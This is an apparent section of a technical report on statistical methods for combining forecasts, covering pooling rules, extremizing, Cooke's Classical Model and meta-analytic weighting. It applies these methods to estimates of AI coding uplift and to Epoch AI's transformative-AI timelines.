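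The result of quantile averaging depends on the scale. Averaging the uplift factors themselves gives a median of 2x, while averaging their logarithms, which suits multipliers better, gives 1.73x. The other two pools give the same result on either scale.

The geometric pool depends instead on how the modeller divides up the possible outcomes. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three events, exactly one of which must happen. Three experts each give a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. Pooling the odds for each event separately gives each one 32.5%, which adds up to less than 100%. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, notes that for a yes/no question, pooling the odds is the same as taking geometric means of the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100%. Rescaling across all three events would give a third each, so the first event would get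 33.3% when pooled with the other two but 32.5% when pooled as a yes/no question.

### Whether to keep the disagreement

Howerton and colleagues recommend choosing a pooling method based on why the sources disagree. If the sources represent rival accounts of how the world works, the truth probably lies near one of them, so the pooled distribution should keep both peaks. If they are noisy measurements of the same thing, the truth probably lies between them, so the method should average out their differences.

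They illustrated this with a simulated epidemic in a population of 1,000. Two of their four models assumed that immunity wears off and two assumed that it doesn't, which greatly affects the total number of cases in a year. For that total, quantile averaging put one of its peaks between the outcomes that the two kinds of model predicted, and the linear pool scored better on 84% of the simulated outcomes. For the worst single week, waning immunity hardly mattered, and the models differed mainly in their estimates of how fast the disease spread. Quantile averaging then did better on 54% of outcomes, or on 71% when the true rate was the average of the models' rates. The simulation favored both methods because the true rate always lay within the models' range.

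The estimates of coding uplift fit neither description well. They aren't rival theories, since nobody thinks the uplift must be either 1x or 3x, but they aren't just noisy either. Developers withheld tasks from METR's follow-up trial, which lowered its results, and survey respondents probably exaggerated. If both biases are real, the true uplift is somewhere in the middle, where the linear pool puts only 9% of its probability. Greenblatt's guess of 1.75x for research engineering would fall in that range.

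This favours quantile averaging, which also has some evidence behind it beyond this example. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, cites a study by Busetti in which quantile averaging did better than both linear and geometric pooling when the individual forecasts had large biases. Still, an 82% probability of a value between 1.5x and 2.5x is far too confident for evidence this poor. The two biases would cancel only if they were about the same size, and nobody has measured either in late 2026. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes a compromise between the linear pool and quantile averaging. Correcting each estimate of coding uplift for its likely bias before pooling would make the choice of pool matter less.

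The width of the linear pool can help or hurt, depending on how well calibrated its sources are. A source is calibrated if, for example, the events to which it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. McAndrew and colleagues report a proof that a linear pool of calibrated distributions is too spread out. If the sources are overconfident, though, the extra width helps to offset their overconfidence. Distributions made from METR's confidence intervals will be overconfident, because those intervals leave out bias.

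Razafindralambo and colleagues prove that, whatever the outcome, a linear or geometric pool with equal weights gives it a log density at least as high as the average of the sources' log densities. Scored this way, pooling is never worse than picking a source at random is on average, though it can be much worse than picking the best source.

### Extremizing

If several forecasters who know different things all put an event at 90%, their combined knowledge should usually justify more than 90%, but any weighted average of their forecasts is still 90%. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, use this example to explain the more general result that a weighted average of differing calibrated forecasts is underconfident, meaning it stays too close to the base rate (how often such events happen in general).

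Extremizing corrects for this by moving the pooled forecast away from the base rate. In Satopää and Ungar's example, it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters have evidence that rain is more likely than usual, so extremizing should raise the 30%. People often describe extremizing as pushing a forecast towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer, but that would lower this forecast.

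One way to do it works on the logarithms of the odds:

extremized log odds = base log odds + a × (average log odds − base log odds)

The factor a depends on how much information the sources share. If they all have the same information, a should be 1, which changes nothing. If n equally weighted sources each update correctly from the same base rate on independent evidence, a should be n, which gives the same answer as applying Bayes' rule to each piece of evidence in turn. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives two examples. In the first, two experts start from 50%, find independent evidence and each arrive at 25%. Each has found 3:1 evidence against the event, which makes 9:1 together, so the combined probability should be 10%. In the second, they start from 10% and each arrive at 25%. Their evidence is then 3:1 in favour, and the combined probability should be 50%. The right adjustment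 to the same two forecasts is therefore downward when the base rate is 50% and upward when it is 10%.

In practice, sources share some of their information and a lies somewhere in between. Neyman and Roughgarden studied sources with diminishing returns, where each additional source adds less new information (*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, 2024). They found that if the aggregator knows the base rate, moving the average away from it by a constant factor gives a considerably better worst-case guarantee than is possible without that knowledge.

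AI forecasting rarely meets these conditions. Many forecasters have read the same few reports, and nobody has a base rate for the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Extremizing such forecasts could easily count the same evidence twice.

### Epoch AI's review of timelines

In 2023, Epoch AI reviewed ten forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive, five from explicit models and five from people's overall judgement. Most of the forecasts date from 2022 or earlier, so they don't reflect current opinion. The review is still useful because Epoch published the probabilities and the credibility weights, so anyone can repeat the pooling.

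Epoch asked eight members of staff how likely each model's assumptions and methodology were to be essentially accurate, scaled each person's answers to add up to 1, and averaged the results across the group.

| Model | What it is based on | Transformative AI by 2050 | Average weight | Range of raters' weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Computing power that AI would need, inferred from brains and evolution | 47% | 0.50 | 0.14–0.83 |
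| Semi-informative priors | How long researchers have tried without success | 11% | 0.28 | 0.08–0.50 |
| Insights-based model | The pace of past discoveries | 8% | 0.03 | 0–0.15 |
| Whole brain emulation | When people could simulate a human brain | 25% | 0.03 | 0–0.07 |
| Phase transitions | Past jumps to faster economic growth | 8% | 0.16 | 0.04–0.29 |

The linear pool of these values is 0.50 × 47% + 0.28 × 11% + 0.03 × 8% + 0.03 × 25% + 0.16 × 8%, or about 29%. The geometric pool is about 24% if the modeller uses only two outcomes, "by 2050" and "later". If the modeller instead pools the densities over four periods, divided at 2030, 2050 and 2100, the geometric pool for "by 2050" is about 26%.

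Epoch's own figure is 27%. It fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each model's known probabilities and averaged the curves, rather than pooling the table directly. Because of the fitting, Epoch's pooled probability for 2030 is 8%, while the table values give 6%. A modeller could get 8% from the table only by putting all the weight on biological anchors.

Giving all five models equal weight lowers the linear pool for 2050 to about 20%. Trimming, a common defence against outliers, drops the highest and lowest probabilities and averages the rest, which lowers the result to 15%. But here it discards biological anchors, the model that Epoch's staff trusted most. Trimming makes much more sense when an outlier is likely to be a mistake than when it may be the best source.

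The choice of rater makes the biggest difference. When the linear pool uses one rater's weights at a time, its result ranges from 16% to 41%. The rater whose weights produce 16% gave biological anchors a weight of 0.14, and the one whose weights produce 41% gave it 0.83.

Epoch warns that the sources define their target differently and so forecast slightly different events, but some of the differences look larger than that. The emulation model estimates when people could simulate a human brain, which is not the same as transformative AI or necessary for it. Among the judgement-based forecasts, the forecasting team Samotsvety predicted when an AI could pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which it has to be indistinguishable from a highly capable human with access to experts. Pooling such forecasts gives a probability that doesn't belong to any well-defined event, whatever the weights.

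### Rival models and considered judgements

Epoch pooled the five models linearly and the five judgement-based forecasts geometrically. For the models, it relied on a rule of probability. If exactly one set of assumptions is correct, then

P(AI by 2050) = P(assumptions 1) × P(AI by 2050, given assumptions 1) + P(assumptions 2) × P(AI by 2050, given assumptions 2) + …

This is a linear pool in which each weight is the probability that a model's assumptions are right. Because the pool is linear, averaging the eight raters' weights before pooling gives the same result as averaging their separate pools.

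The argument is valid, but the five models don't satisfy its premises very well. First, they aren't mutually exclusive. Brain emulation and machine learning are different routes to advanced AI, and both could succeed. If the 47% and the 25% were the chances of two independent routes, the chance that at least one succeeds by 2050 would be 60%, but a linear pool can never exceed its highest input.

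The semi-informative priors model deliberately leaves out most of what people know about AI and bases its forecast only on the length of the search, so it isn't really a rival to biological anchors either. Someone who then learns about trends in computing power should update that initial forecast, not average it with the new estimate. Epoch described the models as roughly "prior-forming" and the judgements as "posterior-forming", which fits this objection better than the idea of five competing theories.

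The weights also have to cover the possibility that all five models are wrong. Epoch scaled the models' weights to add up to 1, so the raters could not reserve any probability for that case. If they had reserved 0.3 and used the 57% from Epoch's pool of judgements for that case, the figure for 2050 would have risen from 29% to about 37%.

For the judgements, Epoch reasoned that each forecaster had already considered all the evidence they knew of, so it made more sense to follow what it called forecasting best practices. The main theoretical argument for the geometric pool is that it gives the same result whether new evidence shared by the sources is applied before or after pooling. If the sources at 10% and 50% both learn something that triples the odds, they move to 25% and 75%, and the geometric pool of those is 50%. Pooling first gives 25%, and tripling those odds also gives 50%. The linear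 pool gives 50% if the sources update first, but pooling first gives 30%, which becomes 56% after the update.

This apparent defect of the linear pool disappears if the weights update too. Suppose the new evidence had a 75% chance of appearing if the event was going to happen and a 25% chance otherwise. The evidence then had a 50% chance of appearing according to the source at 50%, and a 30% chance according to the source at 10%. Changing the weights in proportion, to 0.625 and 0.375, makes the linear pool of the updated estimates, 75% and 25%, equal to 56%, which matches the result of pooling first and then updating. When the sources are rivals, evidence changes which one to believe, and the linear pool can reflect this in its weights. Epoch's distinction between models and judgements is therefore sensible in principle, even though its five models are poor examples of rivals.

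For the judgements, the choice of pooling method made little difference. With Epoch's weights, both pools give 57% for 2050. For 2100, the linear pool gives 85% and the geometric pool 88%. The individual forecasts for 2050 all lay between 40% and 63%, and the two methods differ little when the probabilities are close together and far from 0% and 100%.

### Method against weights

Epoch found that the combined timeline from the models was sensitive to the weights, and "even more so to choice of aggregation methodology". The published table doesn't support this for 2050, where switching from the linear to the geometric pool changes the result by 5 percentage points and changing the rater changes it by up to 25. For 2100, both pools give about 51% with the average weights.

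Epoch's explanation was that the models disagree enormously and some leave a lot of probability for the distant future. This matters more for the median date than for the probability by 2050. Epoch's linear pool has a median of 2089. Quantile averaging would put it after 2101, even if every median that Epoch lists only as "after 2100" or "after 3000" fell right at that limit. Quantile averaging is also very sensitive to how late those medians are. The insights-based model has a weight of just 0.03, but every extra thousand years in its median would add 30 years to the average.

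But the raters' weights also move the median a long way. The linear pool gives 69% by 2100, with a median well before then, under the weights of the rater who most favors biological anchors, and 33% under the weights of the rater who least favors them. The table shows that both choices matter, but the weights matter more for the probability by a given year, which is what most readers would ask about.

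Experiments on questions with known answers also suggest that weights matter a great deal. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) pooled the forecasts of pairs of language models on yes/no questions and compared each pair with the most accurate single model in its group, which was never part of the pair. With equal weights, the linear pool did at least as well as that model for 6.2% of the 1,121 pairs, and the geometric pool for 4.6%. When Peng and colleagues set the weights using other questions, these shares rose to 28.1% for the linear pool and 7.5% for the geometric pool. The choice of pool therefore made little difference with equal weights but a large difference with the better weights.

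Part of this improvement may come from scaling all the linear pool's probabilities up or down rather than from better weighting, because the learned weights did not have to add up to 1. But Douven found a similar advantage with a different method. On 94 questions that resolved after the language models' training data ended, two pooling rules trained on 160 earlier questions were more accurate than the simple averages and each of the 15 models alone.

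Both experiments depended on questions that had already resolved. Epoch's raters had no such questions for transformative AI, so they weighted each model by how convincing they found it.

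## Setting weights from answers that can be checked

When the sources are people, a modeller can ask them seed questions, whose answers the modeller knows or will soon learn, and give more weight to those who answer well. The mathematician Roger Cooke set out a method for this, the Classical Model, in a 1991 book. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) lists nuclear safety, food-borne disease and melting ice sheets among the method's uses. In one study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016, a seed question whose answer was 200.

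An experiment can't answer questions like this, so the method can weight Greenblatt or the AI Futures Project but not METR's experiments. The experiments affect the combined estimate only through the judgement of experts who have read them.

### How the Classical Model works

Each expert gives a 5%, 50% and 95% quantile for every seed question. For example, a panel on AI might predict the share of American employers that the Census Bureau would report as using AI in the two weeks to November 1, 2026. Suppose expert A answers 16%, 24% and 32%. These answers divide the possible values into four bins, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The true figure was 25.0%, which falls in the third bin, between 24% and 32%.

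Over many questions, the true values should land in a calibrated expert's bins in roughly those proportions. The statistic that measures the mismatch, as *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* defines it, is

T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

where N is the number of seed questions, s₁ to s₄ are the shares of true values that landed in each bin, and p₁ to p₄ are 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. An empty bin adds nothing. T is zero for a perfect match and grows with the mismatch. The expert's score is then

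statistical accuracy = 1 − F(T)

where F is the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, the standard reference for how large T gets by chance. Statistical accuracy is therefore a p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

With ten seed questions, an expert whose four bins contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values has a T of 0.89 and a statistical accuracy of 0.83, the highest possible with ten questions. If the bins instead contain 4, 1, 1 and 4, the expert's 90% intervals contain only two of the ten true values, so T is 27.25 and the statistical accuracy is about 0.000005.

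An expert could be perfectly calibrated and useless, by giving enormous intervals. The information score measures how narrow the intervals are. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, and extends it at each end by a tenth of its length. If r₁ to r₄ are the fractions of this range that an expert's bins cover, then

information = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

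averaged over the seed questions. Suppose the panel's answers to the Census question ran from 5% to 45%, so that the extended range is 1% to 49%. Expert A's information score on it is 0.70. An expert who answered 20%, 24% and 28%, with an interval half as wide, would get 1.31.

The weight is the product of the two scores, unless statistical accuracy is below a cut-off α:

weight = statistical accuracy × information if statistical accuracy ≥ α, and 0 otherwise

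The analyst divides each weight by the total and uses the results in a linear pool. Here are three invented experts, with no cut-off and with the information scores from the Census question standing in for the averages:

| Expert | True values per bin | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.31 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
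| C | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 0.000005 | 1.31 | 0.000007 | 0.00001 |

If A gives a 20% probability that coding uplift is above 2x, B gives 60% and C gives 90%, the pooled probability is 27%, compared with 57% under equal weights. C's narrow intervals barely raise its weight, because information scores usually differ between experts by a factor of a few, while statistical accuracy scores differ by orders of magnitude.

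The cut-off is there so that experts get their best expected score in the long run only by stating what they really believe. It must be positive for this to hold, but the theory doesn't specify its size. *Response to discussants* (Cooke, 2008) credits Simon French with the usual solution, which is to try every cut-off, score each resulting pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keep the cut-off whose pool scores best. In the example, any cut-off between 0.10 and 0.83 removes B and leaves only A's forecast. The volcanologist Willy Aspinall prefers a cut-off low enough for everyone to keep some weight. Cooke thought this wasn't quite consistent with the theory but conceded that it had worked well.

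### Does it beat equal weights?

The first large comparison covered 45 studies, and the Classical Model's performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that the comparison scored the pools on the same seed questions that had set the weights, and that it measured success by statistical accuracy times information, which is also the formula for the weights.

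Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, had already raised the first objection and tested it. He removed one seed question at a time, set the weights using the others, and used those weights to predict the one he removed. Performance weights won in 9 of 14 studies. Chance alone would produce at least nine wins about one time in five, so the result wasn't statistically significant.

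Cooke checked half of Clemen's numbers and found them right, but objected to the method of removing one question at a time and predicting it from the rest. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and it lands heads five times and tails five times. The experts have done equally well, so the pool should give tails 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the pool gives the missing tail only 32%. Removing a head likewise leaves the pool giving heads only 32%. The test is biased against performance weights because removing a question raises the weight of whoever got it wrong.

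Cooke instead split the seed questions of 13 larger studies in half, set weights on each half and tested them on the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Other researchers got mixed results. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies and then none in 40, although they had used the removal method. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani tried every possible split in 62 studies, and performance weights did better in 45.

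*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) applied Eggstaff's approach to 33 newer and generally better-run studies. On the questions used to set the weights, performance weights did better in 32 of the studies. In cross-validation, which used 80% of the questions to set the weights and the rest to test them, they did better in 26, a result that would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. The typical margin shrank from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4.

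That remaining margin came entirely from information. In cross-validation, the performance-weighted pools had about three quarters of the statistical accuracy of the equal-weighted ones and twice the information, for a product of about 1.5. Doubling the information roughly halves the width of a 90% interval, so performance weighting produces much narrower forecasts that are somewhat less well calibrated. Whether that is better depends on what the forecast is for. Someone who mainly wants to avoid false confidence in a simulation's inputs could reasonably choose equal weights.

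Cooke and colleagues later extended the database to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of the studies. If the earlier results stood, they must have done better in all 16 of the added studies. In cross-validation, mean statistical accuracy was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. Both are close to the average of about 0.5 expected from a perfectly calibrated expert, but the test is very weak. A study with ten seed questions leaves two for testing, and a pool whose 90% intervals miss one of the two answers can still score about 0.19.

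Eggstaff's team partly answered the second objection, about the measure used to compare the pools, by also checking which pool's median was closer to the true value. The weights don't directly reward this. The performance-weighted median was closer in 74% of 75 million predictions on questions that had not been used to set the weights. Those predictions reuse the same 62 studies, so their number doesn't show how certain the result is, but the result doesn't depend on Cooke's formula. Cooke took part in most of the favourable comparisons, which is a reason for some caution, though the data are public and Clemen and others have used them to argue against the method.

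The same database is also evidence against quantile averaging, which had some advantages for coding uplift. Colson and Cooke report that its statistical accuracy fell below 0.05 in 18 of the 33 studies, because averaging quantiles makes the combined interval too narrow. On the salmonella question, a few very high answers pulled the average of the experts' medians up to 533, while the median of the linear pool was close to the true 200, even with equal weights. Averaging logarithms would reduce the effect of those high answers, but not the overconfidence.

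### Luck, skill and the number of questions

Equal weighting makes most sense if the differences between experts are mostly luck. Cooke and colleagues tested whether they are by randomly reassigning the answers to each seed question among a panel's members, a thousand times per study. If luck explained the differences, the real panel's average accuracy should have exceeded 95% of the scrambled panels' averages in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20, which shows that some experts are better than others at answering these questions, or at least more consistent. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck alone might explain the differences in about one study in five.

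The differences can also be very large. Only 140 of the 530 experts had a statistical accuracy above 0.05. A few questions are enough to detect differences this large, but not small ones. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, calculated that an expert whose 90% intervals contain the true value only 60% of the time still has a 14% chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated expert on ten questions. If the intervals contain it 80% of the time, even 50 questions aren't enough to tell the two experts apart reliably. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate by Bolger and Rowe, who are critics of the method, that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgements.

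With so few questions, one answer can change the weights a lot. In a study of how pollutants spread through the atmosphere, with 23 seed questions, the leading expert had a weight of 0.77. When Cooke removed the questions one at a time, that weight ranged from 0.41 to 1. The weights were even less stable in a study of ice sheets. Eight of its 20 experts got some weight at least once in cross-validation, and for seven of those eight the weight ranged from 0 to 1. The database is therefore better evidence for performance weighting as a general policy than for any one set of weights.

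What counts as a good answer is also disputed. Cooke compares two weather forecasters who each use ten probabilities, from 5% to 95%, and give each probability on a hundred days. The first is perfectly calibrated, meaning that it rains on 5% of the 5% days, 15% of the 15% days and so on. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The second forecaster does better on the quadratic score, a common measure that scores each forecast separately, by 0.835 to 0.665. Cooke regards this as a serious fault in the score, since the second forecaster's probabilities are badly wrong. But that forecaster can tell every wet day from every dry one, and a user who noticed could replace the forecasts below 50% with 0% and those above with 100%. A modeller who can correct an expert's probabilities in this way has less reason to give so much weight to calibration.

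Newer work hasn't settled on one score. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) compared five scores on 6,864 estimates and found that they behave differently. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) found that one of the alternatives is competitive with the Classical Model on both statistical accuracy and percentage error. It also found that scores varied more between questions than between experts, so the choice of seed questions may matter at least as much as the formula.

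### Seed questions with a common cause

The chi-square distribution in the accuracy formula assumes that the seed questions are independent. Analysts often break this assumption by asking about the same indicator in several regions or years. If terrorism surges worldwide, for example, the true number of attacks will be above most experts' medians in every region. An expert whose uncertainty about each region was reasonable then gets a very poor score because of a single surprise.

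Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated this problem. Every expert under test was calibrated, so only about 5% should have had a statistical accuracy below 0.05. When the questions shared a strong common driver, the share was 14% with ten questions, 39% with 30 and 68% with 100. The share rose because the formula treated each added question as new evidence.

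Calleo's correction replaces N in the formula for T with an effective number of seed questions, which is the number of independent questions that would carry the same information. In three studies, of political violence, terrorism and oil markets, 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. These estimates depend on how the analyst describes the links between questions, and other reasonable choices gave anything from about 8 to 15. The correlation between two questions is calculated from where the true values fall within an expert's distributions, so it measures whether the expert tends to be surprised in the same direction on both. If this correlation is at least 0.25 for every pair, the seed questions can't carry more information than about 15 independent ones, however many there are.

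The corrected scores did not produce better forecasts. Calleo simulated panels of eight experts, some of them biased or overconfident, with 20 seed questions, and tested the pools on new questions. The table gives the pools' average error on those new questions relative to equal weights, as a range over two kinds of panel and three strengths of dependence.

| Weights | Optimized cut-off | No cut-off |
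|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.94 to 1.01 | 0.81 to 0.84 |
| Corrected scores | 0.95 to 1.01 | 0.83 to 0.86 |

The cut-off mattered far more than the correction. Without a cut-off, performance weights had 14% to 19% less error than equal weights. Optimizing the cut-off lost most of that gain because it put almost all the weight on one or two experts. This also happens in real studies. In the political violence study, all 15 experts had a statistical accuracy below 0.001, but the optimized weights still gave one of them 98% of the pool.

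Colson and Cooke found that optimizing helped considerably, but they compared the two versions on the same questions used to set the cut-off, where optimizing is almost certain to help. Calleo's comparison is fairer, though it is only a simulation with idealized, bell-shaped uncertainties. On this evidence, Aspinall's practice of keeping every expert in the pool looks better than the standard procedure.

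The original scores did slightly better than the corrected ones because the experts whose original scores were too low mostly performed poorly anyway. Calleo concludes that the correction makes a score mean what it should, but doesn't by itself improve a forecast.

Common causes also weaken the evidence that performance weights work. When an analyst randomly splits related questions into a set for weighting and a set for testing, both sets contain the same surprise, so experts who happened to be right about it do well on both. Calleo recommends keeping related questions on the same side of the split. The scrambling test seems to have a similar weakness. In a good year, an optimist is right on most questions, and shuffling the answers breaks up that run whether it came from skill or from a single lucky guess. Nobody knows how many of the 42 wins in 49 are due to this.

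### Choosing seed questions about AI

Benchmark scores are convenient seed questions for AI forecasters because they are plentiful, resolve within months and have public answers. However, they are also very likely to move together. Developers usually test a new model on many benchmarks at once, and a better training method or a larger training run can raise its scores in coding, mathematics and science at the same time. Twenty benchmark questions about one year may therefore be nearly equivalent to the single question of whether AI progressed faster than people expected.

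Suppose two forecasters answer ten benchmark questions and progress turns out faster than most people expected. The numbers of true values in the bullish forecaster's four bins are 1, 4, 4 and 1, and in the cautious forecaster's they are 0, 1, 5 and 4. Calleo's formula gives a statistical accuracy of 0.83 for the bullish forecaster and 0.002 for the cautious one. If their intervals are equally informative, the bullish forecaster gets almost 400 times as much weight.

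Now suppose every pair of questions has a correlation of 0.5, an invented but plausible figure. The ten questions then carry about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and the scores become 0.96 and 0.17. The bullish forecaster now gets only about six times as much weight as the cautious one, whose share rises from 0.3% to 15%.

Calleo's simulations may not justify leaving the harsher weights alone for a panel of competent AI forecasters who differ mainly in how fast they expect progress to be. The simulations tested the pools on new questions with a freshly drawn surprise, and many of the simulated experts were clearly bad. In the AI panel, the bullish forecaster will keep winning and deserves the weight if the surprise persists, but if it was a one-off, next year's forecast will lean too heavily on someone who was lucky last year. Ten benchmark results from a single year can't show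 which is true.

More varied questions would help. A panel could forecast benchmark scores, but also business adoption, the price of computing power, hiring and the passage of laws, preferably over several years. Calleo advises recording what each question measures, and for which place and period, which takes little effort and makes it possible to estimate the dependence later. But the more independent the questions are, the less informative they may be about the parameter the modeller cares about, because someone who is good at predicting legislation may know little about programming.

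Language models are easier to test, since they can answer any number of seed questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to groups of them, with separate seed questions for each subject. The weights didn't need many seed questions to be useful. Simple averages and majority votes were competitive when all the models were strong, but Cooke's weights had a clearer advantage when the group included unreliable ones. This fits the data on human experts, where the method is good at finding those who are badly wrong and much worse at ranking the rest.

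Coding uplift poses a further difficulty because nobody knows its true value even afterwards. The closest seed question would be something like "What will METR's next trial report?" In METR's follow-up, the returning developers finished tasks with AI in 18% less time. One forecaster might have predicted this because they believed AI was barely helping, and another because they believed it was helping a great deal but that developers would withhold the tasks where it helped most. Both would get the same score and the same weight, even though their estimates of the uplift at a leading AI company would be far apart.

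## Correcting for bias, excess disagreement and shared data

METR's trials can't answer seed questions, so a modeller who wants to weight the trials directly needs another method. The usual one treats each estimate as the true value plus an error, and gives more weight to estimates with smaller errors. Medical researchers use it to combine clinical trials, and physicists use it to combine measurements of physical constants.

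### Weighting by stated error

In inverse-variance weighting, each source supplies an estimate y and a standard error s, and

combined estimate = Σ(y / s²) / Σ(1 / s²)

standard error of the combined estimate = 1 / √Σ(1 / s²)

where Σ is a sum over all the sources. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Chapter 10*, of the Cochrane Handbook, the standard manual for reviews of medical evidence, explain that these weights make the combined estimate as precise as possible. That holds only if the sources all estimate the same quantity and their errors are independent and unbiased.

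The calculation uses logarithms, as in the earlier comparison of METR's trials. The modeller gets each METR standard error by dividing the width of its 95% interval on the log scale by 3.92.

| Source | Speedup | Logarithm | Standard error | Weight, METR only | Weight, with the poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, returning developers | 1.22x | 0.198 | 0.144 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| METR, new recruits | 1.04x | 0.041 | 0.063 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
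| Anthropic's staff poll | 4x | 1.386 | 0.1 (assumed) | – | 0.25 |
| Combined estimate | | | | 1.07x | 1.5x |

The two METR groups alone give 1.07x, or about 6% less time per task, with a 95% interval from 0.95x to 1.20x.

Anthropic gave no standard error for its poll. An error of 0.1 would fit 130 answers that typically differed from the average by a factor of about three. Adding the poll with that error raises the combined estimate to 1.5x, with an interval from 1.35x to 1.65x. The new estimate is well above the new recruits' interval, far below the poll's, and only just inside the returning developers' interval, which ends at 1.61x.

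The formula produces this false precision because stated errors don't include bias. If Anthropic had polled ten times as many people and gotten the same answers, the poll's weight would rise to 77% and the combined estimate to 3.0x, even though the larger poll's answers would be just as exaggerated.

Narrow ranges from models cause the same problem. METR (2026) used code output to model the uplift of Anthropic's researchers, and got 2.33x to 2.66x under one set of assumptions. METR also listed reasons why the new code may not be equivalent to the old. For example, AI might write more than twice as much code for the same function, or researchers might use it for low-stakes code of little value. A modeller who mistook the range for a 95% interval would give this estimate 69% of the total weight, more than METR's randomised trial and Anthropic's poll combined.

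### Random effects

A random-effects model drops the assumption that every source estimates the same quantity. It supposes that each source has its own true value, and that these values scatter around a common mean with variance τ². The weight of each source becomes

weight = 1 / (s² + τ²)

To estimate τ², the analyst first measures how much the sources disagree:

Q = Σ(y − combined estimate)² / s²

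If chance explained all the disagreement among n sources, Q would be about n − 1. For the three estimates of coding uplift it should be about 2, and it is 131. The simplest method, which DerSimonian and Laird proposed in 1986, turns this excess into τ² with the formula

τ² = (Q − (n − 1)) / (Σw − Σw² / Σw), where w = 1 / s²

and gives 0.62. The largest s² is only 0.02, so the stated errors hardly matter any more. Each source gets about a third of the weight, and the combined estimate is 1.7x.

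This looks more sensible than 1.5x, but the method uses no information about which sources are biased. Deeks and colleagues warn that a random-effects average is right only if overestimates balance underestimates, which they consider unlikely. When the weights are nearly equal, the average also depends largely on how many sources give high or low estimates. Adding METR's survey, with its median of 3x, would raise the average to about 2.0x. Treating METR's two groups as one source would raise the original 1.7x to 2.1x, even though the evidence is the same.

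Three or four sources are also too few to estimate τ² well. *Empirical evidence about inconsistency among studies in a pair‐wise meta‐analysis* gives an example of five trials of a treatment for bone pain, where the estimate of τ² was 1.06, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 20.6. The same calculation for the three estimates of uplift gives an interval from 0.14 to 21.

The usual interval for the combined estimate ignores this uncertainty and runs from 0.7x to 4.2x. A common correction, the Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method, widens it to between 0.3x and 11x. Deeks and colleagues say that with two or three studies the usual interval is probably too narrow and the corrected one is often far too wide, and they advise reviewers to compare the two. Duan, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Novel approaches for random-effects meta-analysis of a small number of studies*, proposed methods that did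 better in simulations of two to ten trials, but they note that no method is generally accepted.

According to *Predictive distributions were developed for the extent of heterogeneity in meta-analyses*, just under 75% of 22,453 Cochrane meta-analyses had five or fewer studies, which is little data for estimating τ². Medical analysts can partly solve this by using such a collection to work out how much studies of a given kind usually disagree, and starting from that figure instead of estimating τ² from scratch, but AI forecasters have no comparable collection.

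### The Birge ratio

Physicists often deal with excess disagreement differently. Laboratories that measure Newton's gravitational constant try to account for every source of error they can identify, yet their results differ by much more than their stated errors allow. Bodnar and Eriksson (2021), in *Bayesian model selection*, call the unexplained part "dark uncertainty". The Birge ratio compares the actual disagreement with the expected amount:

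Birge ratio = √(Q / (n − 1))

The analyst multiplies every stated error by this ratio. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (2019) reports a ratio of 3.6 for 16 measurements of the gravitational constant. The Particle Data Group and CODATA, which publish recommended values for physics, routinely use this method.

METR's two groups have a Birge ratio of 1.0, so their disagreement needs no correction. With the poll included, the ratio is 8.1 and the interval widens to between 0.7x and 3.3x. The estimate stays at 1.5x because multiplying every error by the same number leaves the relative weights unchanged.

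The method therefore assumes that every source has understated its error by the same factor. *Model selection in the average of inconsistent data* (2020) proves that, under this assumption, the Birge ratio is the most probable value of that factor. The assumption is plausible for laboratories with similar habits, but not for a randomised trial and an opinion poll. *Atomic clock frequency ratios with fractional uncertainty ≤ 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁸* (2025) warns that the Birge method can bias the average when the excess scatter is large compared with the stated errors, as it is here.

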